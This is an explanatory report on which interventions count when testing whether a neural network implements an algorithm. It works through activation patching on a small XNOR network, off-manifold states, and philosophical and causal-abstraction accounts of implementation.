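# Which interventions count when testing whether a neural network implements an algorithm

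## What is tested when a network is said to implement an algorithm

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants are set by training rather than by a programmer. Training adjusts the constants until the outputs are good, but afterwards nobody knows how the network gets from input to output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out, and they often claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) claims that Llama, a family of language models from Meta, uses base-10 addition when it reasons about cyclic concepts.

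To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers usually overwrite some of the numbers the network has computed partway through, let it carry on, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. But overwriting can leave the network in a state that no ordinary input would have produced, and researchers disagree about whether its behaviour in such a state is evidence of anything.

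A network's outputs alone cannot settle which algorithm it implements. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two and then the third, or use another method, and the answer to 1 + 3 + 5 would be 9 either way. To test whether a particular location in the network holds the sum of the first two numbers, we can run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the value at that location, which should represent 9. We then run it on 1, 3, 5 and, partway through, replace the value at the same location with the recorded one. If the location does hold the partial sum, the network should output 9 + 5 = 14. Because 14 is the correct total for neither input, that output would be hard to explain unless the location carried the partial sum.

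### Algorithms and networks as causal models

A network computes in layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, and each number is a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, usually passed through a simple non-linear function. The example below uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. An activation is a number, or a pattern of numbers, that the network computes at some internal location while it processes an input.

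Comparing a network with an algorithm requires describing both in the same language. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that sets its value from the values of some others. Running the model means setting the inputs and applying the rules in order.

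One example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons and several other species have not managed it.

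An obvious algorithm uses three comparisons to check whether the inputs are equal in both of two pairs or unequal in both. Let the inputs A1 to A4 each be 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 = A2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 compares A3 and A4 in the same way. The output C is 1 if B1 = B2 and 0 otherwise. An XNOR gate returns 1 exactly when its two binary inputs are equal, so this algorithm is a circuit of three XNOR gates.

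A hard intervention on a causal model holds a variable at a chosen value and overrides the rule that normally sets it. On the input (0, 1, 1, 0), both pairs mismatch, so B1 = 0, B2 = 0 and C = 1. If we hold B2 at 1, C becomes 0, even though A3 and A4 have not changed. A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons for variables and weighted sums for rules, so we can intervene on it in the same way. The hard part is saying which intervention on the network corresponds to which on the algorithm.

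### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues build a network for this task with four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The sums below show all of its weights, where h and g stand for the neurons of the first and second hidden layers.

| First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) | g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) | y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4) |
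| h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) | g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2) | |
| h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) | g3 = ReLU(h1 + h2) | |
| h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3) | g4 = ReLU(h3 + h4) | |

At most one of h1 and h2 is positive, and their sum is the distance between x1 and x2. Write a = |x1 − x2| and b = |x3 − x4|. The whole network then boils down to

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

The output runs backwards, in that y = 0 stands for C = 1 (the relations agree) and any positive y stands for C = 0. Two inputs show it at work:

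| | Input (0, 1, 1, 1) | Input (0, 1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 to h4 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| g1 to g4 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output y | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | ReLU(−1.98) = 0 |
| Meaning | C = 0, relations differ | C = 1, relations agree |

The last two weights are negative, but at least one circulating copy of the paper prints them as +0.99. This must be an error, because two mismatched pairs would then give y = 1.98 and the wrong answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a longer treatment, has −(1 − ε) in the corresponding place, where ε is a small positive number. The code in Geiger's tutorial notebook, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, has −0.999999.

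### The interchange intervention

The claim that this network implements the three-gate circuit needs an alignment map, which specifies which network states stand for which values of the algorithm's variables. Here the pair (h1, h2) stands for B1 and the pair (h3, h4) for B2, and equal activations within a pair mean "same". If x1 = x2, h1 and h2 are both 0; otherwise, one is 1 and the other is 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm, which is allowed because an algorithm can leave out detail.

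Causal abstraction must hold under this map, which means that two procedures must give the same result. The first is to intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. The second is to translate the intervention into the algorithm's terms, apply it to the algorithm, and run that. The interventions for which the two results must match make up the intervention set.

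Researchers nearly always use one kind of intervention, the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and records the activations at the location under test, then runs it on a base input with the recorded activations replacing its own at that location. The experimenter makes the matching swap in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

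In this example, the base is (0, 1, 1, 1), the source is (0, 0, 1, 0), and we replace the base's value of B1 with the source's. In the algorithm, the base has B1 = 0 and B2 = 1. The source has B1 = 1, so after the swap both variables are 1 and C = 1. In the network, the first hidden layer is 0, 1, 0, 0 in the base run. The source run has 0, 0 in the hidden units for the first pair, and copying those over gives 0, 0, 0, 0. Then a = b = 0 and y = 0, so C = 1, as predicted. This is a better test than checking ordinary answers because both inputs give C = 0 without the swap.

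The 16 binary inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for B1. The network passes on all of them, because the source determines whether a is 0 or 1 after any such swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts, and here it is 100%. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, uses three shapes instead of two digits in its version of the example. This gives 81 inputs, 6,561 base-and-source combinations for each intermediate variable, and 531,441 combinations for swapping both at once. The network matches the algorithm on all of them.

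An IIA score always applies to a combination of network, algorithm and alignment. Suppose someone guessed that h1 alone carried B1. The network would perform the task just as well, but swapping h1 would give the predicted output in only 11 of 16 cases. For example, h1 misses the mismatch in a source of (0, 1) because it responds only when x1 is the larger input. A low IIA may therefore mean that the algorithm is wrong, or only that the experimenter chose the wrong alignment. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a high IIA is not conclusive either, because matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the network.

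### Searching for the alignment

In a trained network, unlike one with hand-written weights, we don't know in advance where the algorithm's variables are, and they may not sit in any particular set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a tiny linear network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries some of both. The network answers "true" when the neurons sum to more than 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. If we align p with the first neuron and swap that neuron's value from the source (true, true) into the base (false, true), the algorithm predicts "true". But the neurons sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". If we instead rotate the pair of activations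 back by 20 degrees, make the swap there and undo the rotation, every prediction is correct, because each variable lies along a direction that combines both neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training a rotation matrix. It multiplies the activations at a chosen location by this matrix to express them in new coordinates. It then replaces some of the base's coordinates with the source's, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. If the output differs from what the algorithm predicts for that swap, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment also used to train networks) adjusts the rotation matrix to reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed. After training on many pairs of inputs, the matrix identifies the subspace whose contents, when swapped, best reproduce the algorithm's predictions, and the experimenter reports the IIA of that subspace.

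With this method, Geiger and colleagues reached 100% IIA on a network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples, where no grouping of raw neurons had worked. They also got 100% on a language task, with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But unlike the variables in the equality network, the supposed entailment variable could be split into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network was therefore storing the words themselves and not, or not yet, the relation between them.

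### A patch that no input could produce

Every patch on the XNOR network so far has replaced a whole variable, but we can also replace half of one. The base input (x1, x2) = (0, 1) gives (h1, h2) = (0, 1), and the source input (1, 0) gives (1, 0). Copying only h1 from the source to the base changes the base's pair to (1, 1).

No binary input produces that pair. In fact no input of any kind does, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. The alignment map still has an entry for it, though. Equal activations mean "same", so (1, 1) stands for B1 = 1. The later layers do nothing of the sort with it. They add the two activations and get a = 2, which has the same effect as a mismatch:

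- If x3 = x4, then b = 0 and y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so C = 0. The algorithm, with B1 = B2 = 1, has C = 1.
- If x3 and x4 differ, then b = 1 and y = ReLU(1 − 2.97) = 0, so C = 1. The algorithm, with B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, has C = 0.

The network does not match the algorithm, whatever the other pair is. Does this mean the network does not implement the circuit, even though it was built to do so and is perfect on every whole-variable swap?

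An experimenter can intervene on the whole variable by writing a 1 into both h1 and h2, and the network ends up in the same state as it did under the patch. That the patch split the variable is therefore a weak reason to call it unfair. If something disqualifies the case, it has to be the values written rather than the choice of neurons.

Perhaps the alignment map is at fault. The rule "equal means same" could be replaced with "both zero means same", which agrees with it on every state that any input can produce. The two rules differ at (1, 1), which the new rule classes as "different", just as the later layers do, so the contradiction disappears. The map could also be built from actual runs, as Geiger and colleagues do in *Causal Abstraction*. They assign a meaning only to states that some input realises and leave the map undefined elsewhere. Then (1, 1) has no translation, so the algorithm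 makes no prediction about it that could be contradicted. Data from ordinary runs cannot distinguish these maps, because all three agree on every state that occurs in those runs.

The patch can even count as evidence for the algorithm. In the earlier bad alignment, where h1 alone carried B1, this swap is one of the 11 successes. Base and source both mismatch, so the output should not change under the algorithm, and it does not.

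A better map fixes the problem with (1, 1), but no map that covers every conceivable state can make the network match the algorithm in general. Suppose the activations in a pair can add up to 0, 0.001 or 1. The network classifies two pairs as alike if their totals are equal, and as unlike if their totals are any two different values from this list. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.001, y = 0.999 − 0.991, or about 0.008, which is positive. A variable with only two values can't represent three totals that are all unlike one another. So if implementing the circuit requires agreement under every possible overwriting, with a meaning for every state, the textbook example of a network that implements this circuit does not implement it.

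Researchers have not always been consistent about which interventions the network and the algorithm must agree on. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues define abstraction as agreement under every intervention on the network, but test it with interchange interventions only. In his notebook, Geiger defines abstraction solely as agreement on interchange interventions that target aligned variables. In the paper with the XNOR network, Geiger and colleagues add in a footnote that the kind of abstraction they have in mind concerns interventions constrained by what actually happens in the model across its inputs, which excludes (1, 1). Sutter and colleagues also use a version restricted to swaps between inputs, and note that the original definition requires more. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that the natural choice for neural networks may be to consider only interventions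 that set values that actually arise from the model. This report covers the formal differences between these definitions later, with the choice of intervention set.

A network's states can be sorted into three classes, each broader than the last. A natural state is an activation pattern that occurs on inputs drawn from the distribution the claim is about. With binary inputs, the first hidden layer of the XNOR network has nine natural states. A reachable state is one that some possible input, however unusual, would produce. If the network may receive 0.001 as an input, then the activation pair (0.001, 0) is reachable, though no binary input produces it. An arbitrary state is any state an experimenter can write into the network, including states such as (1, 1) that are neither natural nor reachable. Papers often describe a state outside the region that natural states occupy as off-manifold,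 or divergent.

Using only interchange interventions does not guarantee natural states, even though every number in the patch comes from a real run. Each half of (1, 1) is natural, for example, but the combination is not. This can also happen when the patch replaces a whole variable. In the "p and q" network, the swap that failed replaced everything that was supposed to carry p, and it left the neurons at 0.60 and 0.94, a pair that none of the four true-or-false inputs produces. The network would compute that pair on an input of about (0.88, 0.68), where p and q are each somewhere between false and true. How often patches in large networks do something similar is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

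Whether a state is natural also depends on which inputs the claim covers. The successful swap on the XNOR network left the first hidden layer all zeros, a state the network reaches without intervention on (0, 0, 1, 1). If the claim covered only inputs in which exactly one pair matches, it would still include the base and source of that swap but would exclude (0, 0, 1, 1). The same patch would then have taken the network out of its natural states.

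## Fixing the normal operating conditions the claim covers

The XNOR network agrees with its algorithm when its inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but not if an activation can also be 0.001. Whether this counts against the claim depends on which conditions the claim covers. Philosophers have long argued about the same question for computers, brains and rocks. Their arguments help explain why a test needs interventions and why it might leave some out.

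### Why a match with actual behaviour is too weak

On the simple mapping account, a physical system performs a computation if someone can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that the two sequences match step by step. Any pairing that meets this condition counts.

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, on roughly these terms, every ordinary object performs every computation. His argument concerns finite-state automata, which are machines defined by a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs it for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

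1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven one-minute stretches, and let s1 to s7 be the sets of states the rock passes through in each. No state belongs to two sets.
3. Pick an automaton, such as one that alternates between states A and B. Over seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
4. Let A stand for the rock being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and B for its being in s2, s4 or s6.
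5. Under this pairing the rock also goes through ABABABA, so it implements the automaton.

The recipe works for any automaton that takes no input. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed only that a system implements every automaton that would give the same outputs. This weaker claim is the one that matters for neural networks. Chalmers imagines one machine that always outputs 0 and another that works out whether its input is prime but outputs 0 either way. If Putnam is right, any device that implements the first also implements the second, and it makes no sense to ask which of two algorithms with the same outputs a network uses.

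Chalmers objects that Putnam looked only at what the rock did. To implement the automaton, the rock would also have to make the right transitions in circumstances that did not arise. If a gust of wind had hit it at 12:03, it might have entered a state outside all seven sets. And if the automaton has further states C and D that this run never visits, nothing in the rock corresponds to the rule that D follows C. Putnam's rock matches only a trace of the automaton, meaning the states the automaton goes through on one run. Chalmers doesn't rely on the complaint that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is an arbitrary collection rather than a real state of the rock, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

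Chalmers shows that this demand is not enough either. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that runs through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it) and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position someone leaves it). With the dial at 1, we pair the clock's states with one run of the automaton. With the dial at 2, we pair them with a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and so on until every state of the automaton has a counterpart. The rock would now make the right transition from each of those states, so it would still implement every automaton without inputs. For automata with inputs, a part that records all inputs so far serves the same purpose as the clock. The machine that always outputs 0 would implement the prime tester if it also had a dial and an input record.

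Chalmers traces the problem to the automata, whose states have no parts. He proposes describing a computation as a list of substates, each in its own region of the physical system, and requiring the right transition for every combination of them. A system could still meet this requirement trivially by copying every substate into every region at each step, but with three regions it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps.

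Interchange interventions on a network test for much the same independence, since they change B1 without changing B2. Requiring separate regions would rule out many alignments that DAS finds, such as the one in the "p and q" network, where the two variables share both neurons. But Chalmers suspects that this requirement is too strict and that a weaker kind of independence might be enough.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the view that unrealised possibilities matter. He replies to Chalmers with a more modest version of Putnam's result, which says that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. Their dispute is about minds, and it can seem odd that what a brain would have done in other circumstances affects what it experiences now. But a claim about a network's algorithm covers how the network handles many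 inputs, so a single trace would not support it even if Bishop is right about minds.

### Normal conditions, errors and breakdowns

Chalmers leaves open the circumstances in which the transitions must hold. He requires a system in state p to move to state q however it got into p, "perhaps with some restriction ruling out extraordinary environmental circumstances; perhaps not". Later he asks for the right transition "in all (or perhaps most) situations". The restriction he has in mind would exclude disturbances from outside the system, such as a gust of wind.

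The phrase "however it came to be in p" applies to patching, because a patch is one way to put a network into a state. If the claim covers that state, a wrong result counts against the claim even when a patch produced the state. Chalmers also requires a physical counterpart for every state of the automaton, but he does not explicitly require every physical state to stand for something. His definition therefore allows an alignment map with no entry for (1, 1).

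Normal conditions matter much more in the mechanistic account of computation. In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) explains computers the way biologists explain hearts and engineers explain refrigerators, by describing their parts, what each is for, and how they fit together. A refrigerator that hums but does not cool is defective because its function is to cool, not to hum.

The parts of a digital computer exchange digits. A digit is a physical state, such as a voltage, that belongs to one of a finite number of types. Under normal conditions, the machine must treat digits of the same type alike and digits of different types differently. Piccinini gives no general rule for which conditions are normal. They depend on the technology, and he leaves it to the relevant scientists to work out what the parts are for.

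This makes error possible, whereas under the simple mapping account a system can hardly go wrong, because we can change the pairing to fit whatever it did. For Piccinini, a system miscomputes if it is computing a function but its output is not that function's value for the input. The cause might be a broken part, a design mistake such as a clock with too short a cycle, a programming error, rounding, or a lack of memory. In each case the system fails to do what it is for, and Piccinini classes miscomputation as a kind of malfunction.

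Tucker, in *Miscomputing Individualistically*, thinks that mechanists have confused computing badly with not computing. A calculator with a dead battery doesn't compute anything, so it can't be computing the wrong thing. He finds the confusion in Piccinini's later work and in that of Fresco and Primiero, who see a miscomputation whenever a computing system fails to fulfill the purpose it was designed for.

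To fix this, Tucker separates what a system computes from what it ought to compute. How the system is built fully determines what it computes, including what it would do with inputs it never receives. What it ought to compute depends at least partly on something outside it, such as its designer's intentions, its evolutionary history or its role in a larger system. A system miscomputes when it doesn't compute what it ought to.

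### A logic gate inside and outside its rated voltage

Consider an imaginary AND gate, which should output 1 only if both inputs are 1. Its data sheet specifies a 5-volt supply, with 0 to 1 volts representing the digit 0 and 4 to 5 volts representing the digit 1.

| Condition of the gate | Inputs | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, rated supply | 0.3 V, 4.8 V | 0.2 V | Computes 0, correctly |
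| Faulty transistor, rated supply | 0.3 V, 4.8 V | 4.7 V | Miscomputes: 1 instead of 0 |
| Sound, rated supply | 2.5 V, 4.8 V | 2.1 V | One input is not a digit, so AND has no answer to give |
| Dead battery | 4.9 V, 4.8 V | 0 V | Miscomputes, for Piccinini; does not compute, for Tucker |

The third row does not count against the claim that this is an AND gate. An input of 2.5 volts takes the gate outside its normal conditions without damaging it, and Piccinini says that voltages far enough from the standard values are not digits at all. Burning out a transistor by putting 40 volts through the gate is different, because the gate may then give wrong answers even at its rated voltages.

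Tucker credits Oron Shagrir with observing that we can group voltages into digits in many ways. We could treat everything up to 5 volts as one digit, or split that range at 2.5 volts into two. Suppose a device distinguishes three levels: low (below 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (above 5). It outputs low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and middle in every other case. The device is an AND gate if low and middle both count as 0, and an OR gate if middle and high both count as 1. Both descriptions are correct for all nine combinations of input levels.

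In *Computation Implementation Cognition*, Shagrir asks whether any theory can avoid the result that one system implements several automata at once. Chalmers finds this result acceptable because each description of a system is objectively right or wrong, even if an observer can choose between several, and few systems satisfy a complex one.

Piccinini thinks the right grouping depends on the rest of the machine. If the next component responds to middle as it does to low, then middle is a 0 in this machine. Tucker agrees that we should group states by the differences they make, but he would allow a part to distinguish three digits even when the whole machine distinguishes only two.

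For the XNOR network, Piccinini's criterion favours the alignment map that reads (1, 1) as "different", because the later layers treat that pair as a mismatch. But no map could accommodate an input of 0.001, so the claim needs a condition like the one on the data sheet, requiring inputs to be exactly 0 or 1. An input of 0.001 falls outside this condition, just as 2.5 volts falls outside the data sheet's.

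### Is a patch a test of the mechanism or damage to it?

Patching a network leaves its weights unchanged, so the next run is unaffected. (A later section covers lesion studies, which remove parts.) A patch is like disconnecting the wire between two gates and applying a voltage by hand. If an engineer applies 4.8 volts, the second gate receives an ordinary 1, and its response is evidence about what it computes, even though no gate produced that 1. If she applies 2.5 volts, she learns something about the electronics but not whether the second gate is an AND gate.

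By this standard, a patch tests the claimed mechanism if it writes values that the later layers have to handle under the conditions the claim covers. But a trained network comes with no specification of those values. Its designers chose the form of the inputs and outputs, and training determined the rest.

Piccinini argues that most neural networks work with digits even though their activations vary continuously, because we read their input and output units only when these are near standard values. He does not say this of the layers in between. In 2007 he also thought that typical networks, like logic gates, had no simpler computations inside them. Claims such as the one about base-10 addition in Llama assume that networks do contain simpler computations. Applying normal conditions to hidden activations therefore extends his account to a case he did not have in mind.

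One reason for disregarding stray values in a digital computer does not apply to neural networks. When a computer's memory cell switches from 0 to 1, its voltage passes through values that represent neither digit. This is harmless because the machine is timed so that nothing reads the cell until it has settled. A network's later layers do read whatever values a patch leaves in place, so an experimenter who wants to disregard the result needs another reason.

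Piccinini also says that digits are normally interchangeable, so a component that can hold one type of digit can hold any other. If a network stores B1 and B2 in separate places, we should be able to change B1 without disturbing B2. Chalmers requires the same of his substates. So if a network behaves erratically whenever someone changes B1, the patch may be abnormal, or the network may not store B1 separately. An experimenter who attributes every failure to abnormal conditions will never find out when the second explanation is correct.

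### What could fix a network's normal conditions

Suppose a company trains a network to add whole numbers from 0 to 99, but its users mostly add prices under 10. A researcher claims that the network adds column by column and carries the 1. Which sums does the claim have to cover?

The training distribution is a natural choice. Training shapes a network roughly as evolution shapes a heart, and Tucker mentions evolutionary history as one possible source of norms. Training selected the weights because they gave good answers on sums below 100, so the later layers adapted to the internal states those sums produce. But the training distribution isn't always well defined. A language model learns first from an enormous body of text and then from much smaller sets of examples that shape its behaviour, and it is unclear how much each should count.

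Someone who relies on the network may care more about the inputs it receives in use. But if those inputs are all prices under 10, there is only one column to add, and the network could pass every test by memorising a hundred answers. Also, if use sets the conditions, the network might start or stop implementing column addition when users move on to larger prices, without any change to its weights. Tucker would say that what the network computes stays the same, and that use only affects which part of it we care about.

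Requiring the claim to hold for every possible input is too strict, though it would prevent the researcher from choosing which inputs to cover. If the XNOR network can receive any number, then 0.001 is a possible input and the claim fails. A language model takes sequences of word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and most such sequences are gibberish. Few people who claim that a model adds in base 10 mean that it also does so in the middle of a thousand random fragments. Even this requirement would not cover (1, 1), which no input produces.

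The designers' purpose helps us judge a network's outputs. If they wanted a network that adds numbers of any size, then a wrong answer to 512 + 389 is an error, even though the network never saw such sums in training. But they never specified a method. A network that adds correctly without carrying still does what they wanted, so we can't use their purpose to decide which hidden activations should count as a carried 1. With an electronic gate we can, because its designers also specify its internal voltages.

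The remaining option is to let the researcher's interests fix the normal operating conditions. Piccinini allows this, though it sounds like the least objective option. A heart is for pumping blood if we are explaining circulation, and for making rhythmic noises if we are explaining how doctors diagnose patients by listening. Once we have chosen what to explain, what explains it is a matter of fact. Similarly, a researcher can choose to ask about two-digit sums that need a carry, and whether the claim is true then depends on the network.

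I would combine these by choosing the range of inputs we are interested in, then using the training distribution or the designer's purpose as reasons to think that range is sensible.

The combination also lets others check the range, which is not sensible if the researcher can justify it only by the results of the test.

### Conditions cut to fit the algorithm

If researchers choose the conditions, they can choose ones under which their favourite algorithm passes. Suppose the claim about the XNOR network covers only the eight inputs in which exactly one pair matches. The right answer to all of them is C = 0. Suppose we also replace the later layers with a constant, so that the network still makes both comparisons but always outputs 0.01. It gives the right answer on all eight inputs. It also passes every swap that stays within the states those inputs produce, since such a swap never makes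 both pairs match or both mismatch. By this test, the network implements a circuit that compares the results of the two comparisons, even though its output doesn't depend on them. If we narrow the conditions further, to a single input, the network only has to match one trace, as in Putnam's rock example.

Mechanists reply that a network's function limits which conditions can count as normal. If the function is to judge whether two pairs show the same relation, the normal conditions must include cases where they do. The possibility of miscomputation supports this limit. If "normal" just meant "whenever the network follows the algorithm", every failure would be abnormal and no network could ever make a mistake. The conditions therefore have to be stated without reference to whether the network follows the algorithm, and preferably before the test.

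This reply works only to the extent that we can say what a network's function is. Piccinini stays neutral on what gives a thing its function, and engineers have no settled practice we could defer to for hidden layers. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) doubts that purpose distinguishes computing systems from other systems. He argues that a system computes partly because its states represent something. For a trained network, this would shift the argument to what its activations represent, which is usually what the patching experiment was meant to find out.

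Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini have since developed a different defence, the robust mapping account, which restricts the pairing between physical and computational states instead of the operating conditions. The physical states must carry the same information about how the computation will unfold as the computational states do, and each value of each variable needs its own distinct physical states. These requirements are a serious obstacle to arbitrary pairings, but they do not obviously exclude the constant network, because the algorithm's output is also constant on those eight inputs. A later section covers a theorem about how much an unrestricted alignment map can achieve in neural networks.

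Anderson and Piccinini also describe a stricter standard, which does exclude the constant network. Under this standard, someone must be able to use the system to compute reliably on whatever inputs they choose, and the system must do all the computation itself, leaving none to whoever encodes the inputs or reads the outputs. A user of an XNOR circuit can set all four inputs freely, so the claim has to cover all 16 combinations, and the constant network fails on half of them. They do not require every computing system to meet this standard, but it suits claims about algorithms because the conditions should at least let the algorithm's inputs vary as the algorithm allows.

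Fixing the inputs does not determine which internal states an experimenter may set. None of the 16 inputs to the XNOR network produces the internal state (1, 1), so the experimenter must decide separately whether to test the network there.

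## Choosing the set of permitted interventions

Suppose a claim about the XNOR network covers all 16 binary inputs. An experimenter can still set the hidden layers to any values, so she needs a rule for which of these interventions must have matching effects in the network and the algorithm. Causal modellers have proposed several rules, mostly to decide when a simple model of a system such as a gas or a brain is faithful to a more detailed one. The rules differ in how much they let the researcher choose, and in how they treat an intervention that produces a state that has no counterpart in the algorithm.

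### Letting the modeller choose

Doctors used to think that total cholesterol affected the risk of heart disease, and they tested this by giving patients diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found that it led to less. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) attributes the conflicting results to the use of total cholesterol as the variable. There are two types of cholesterol, one harmful and one protective, and a diet can raise the total by raising either. Raising total cholesterol can therefore mean two different interventions with opposite effects, so a model that contains only the total can't predict the result.

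They propose a test for whether a simple model H is consistent with a detailed model L. The modeller supplies a set of permitted interventions for each, a map τ that translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω that translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every permitted intervention i on L,

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i).

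Rubenstein and colleagues state this for probability distributions, but a network like the XNOR one involves no chance, so the simpler equation is enough.

They also place two conditions on ω. First, every permitted intervention on H must be the translation of at least one on L, so that anything we can do in the simple model corresponds to something we can do in the detailed one. Second, ω must preserve order, meaning that if one intervention on L consists of another plus further settings, the same must hold for their translations. Suppose that fixing one variable in L translates to "hold Y at 1", and that also fixing a second translates to "hold Y at 0". This violates the second condition, because an experimenter who only adds a setting in L would have to undo her first setting in H. If ω preserves order, we can reason about a series of interventions entirely within H.

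All of this applies only to the permitted interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, we can replace a large group of variables with their average, as long as every intervention sets the whole group at once. Setting only one variable shifts the average without fixing its value, so it doesn't correspond to any hard intervention on the average. They note that a larger set of interventions would make their transformations inexact.

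A very small set causes the opposite problem. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) take two unrelated models, allow no interventions on either, and give each a single starting condition. If τ maps every state of one model to the state the other ends up in, each model is an exact transformation of the other. As with Putnam's rock, the models only have to match on one run. Requiring agreement from every starting condition rules this case out, but sparse interventions still make for a weaker connection between the two models (*Neural Causal Abstractions*, 2024).

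### Deriving the interventions from the alignment map

Beckers and Halpern also object to letting the modeller choose ω. Suppose two models each have two binary variables, X1 and X2. In the first model X2 copies X1, and in the second the two are independent. We permit only setting X1 in the first model, and only setting both variables to the same value in the second. If ω pairs "set X1 to 0" with "set both to 0", and likewise for 1, the models agree under every permitted intervention, even though only the first has a causal link between X1 and X2.

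They solve this by deriving ω from τ. For each intervention on L, they take the states of L that remain possible under it and translate each one with τ. If the result is exactly the set of states of H that some intervention on H leaves possible, that intervention is the translation. Otherwise, the intervention on L has no translation. H is a τ-abstraction of L if the two agree under a permitted set of interventions translated this way, and if every state of H is the translation of some state of L.

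The modeller can still leave interventions out. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, explains that the permitted sets are meant to keep only interventions that have a high-level counterpart. Under strong abstraction, the modeller chooses only the map, because L and H must agree under every intervention on L that has a translation, and these translations must include every possible intervention on H.

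Beckers and Halpern found that this requirement can be too strict. In one of their examples, L contains an object's velocity, height and mass, and H contains its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass to 2 kg still allows both energies to take any value, so by the rule above it translates to no intervention on H. But changing an object's mass does change its energy, so strong abstraction fails. The obvious remedy is to forbid setting the mass by itself. In another example, H counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half of a 100 × 100 grid. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500, and many interventions on H would set them to impossible combinations.

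The XNOR network fails for the same reason as the energy model. If we set h1 to 0 and leave h2 alone, B1 could still be either "same" or "different", since h2 could be 0 or 1. The intervention therefore translates to doing nothing to the algorithm. But on an input that begins (1, 0), it changes the first pair of activations to (0, 0), which turns "different" into "same". No alignment map that gives the natural states their correct meanings avoids this.

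The same reasoning seems to refute the averaging result, which Beckers and Halpern count as a success. Fixing one number in a group still lets the average take any value, so this intervention also translates to doing nothing, even though it changes the average. They say that only interventions on whole groups have translations here, which looks like an oversight.

Strong abstraction also allows maps that mix low-level variables. Constructive abstraction requires the low-level variables to be divided into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, though some may belong to no group. The state of each group determines the value of its high-level variable. Beckers and Halpern expect this version to be the most useful in practice. They also conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*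 (2025) offers counterexamples.

### Maps that leave some states without a meaning

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues keep these groups but translate an intervention only if it sets every neuron in a group, so setting h1 alone no longer counts. They also allow the alignment map to leave some states without a meaning, whereas Beckers and Halpern require a meaning for every state. As we saw with (1, 1), nothing the network does in a state without a meaning is a counterexample.

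In the footnote mentioned earlier, from the paper with the XNOR network, Geiger and colleagues contrast constructive abstraction with exact transformation, which allows "off-distribution" interventions because it works with whatever the modeller supplies. Their argument that constructive abstraction is tied to the network's actual inputs goes as follows:

1. Every input to the algorithm corresponds to some input to the network, so the map has to cover those network inputs.
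2. The map must then also give a meaning to every hidden state those inputs produce.
3. Interchange interventions write only such states into each group, so they all have translations.

This shows that the intervention set always includes interchange interventions, but not that they are its only members. If the map gives (1, 1) a meaning, writing (1, 1) is also a permitted intervention. The map printed for the XNOR network gives it one, so the paper's example, taken literally, fails the paper's definition.

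*Causal Abstraction* fixes this by giving meanings only to hidden states that some input produces. A claim can still fail if two inputs produce the same hidden state but the algorithm's variable should have different values on them, because then no map from hidden states to values is possible.

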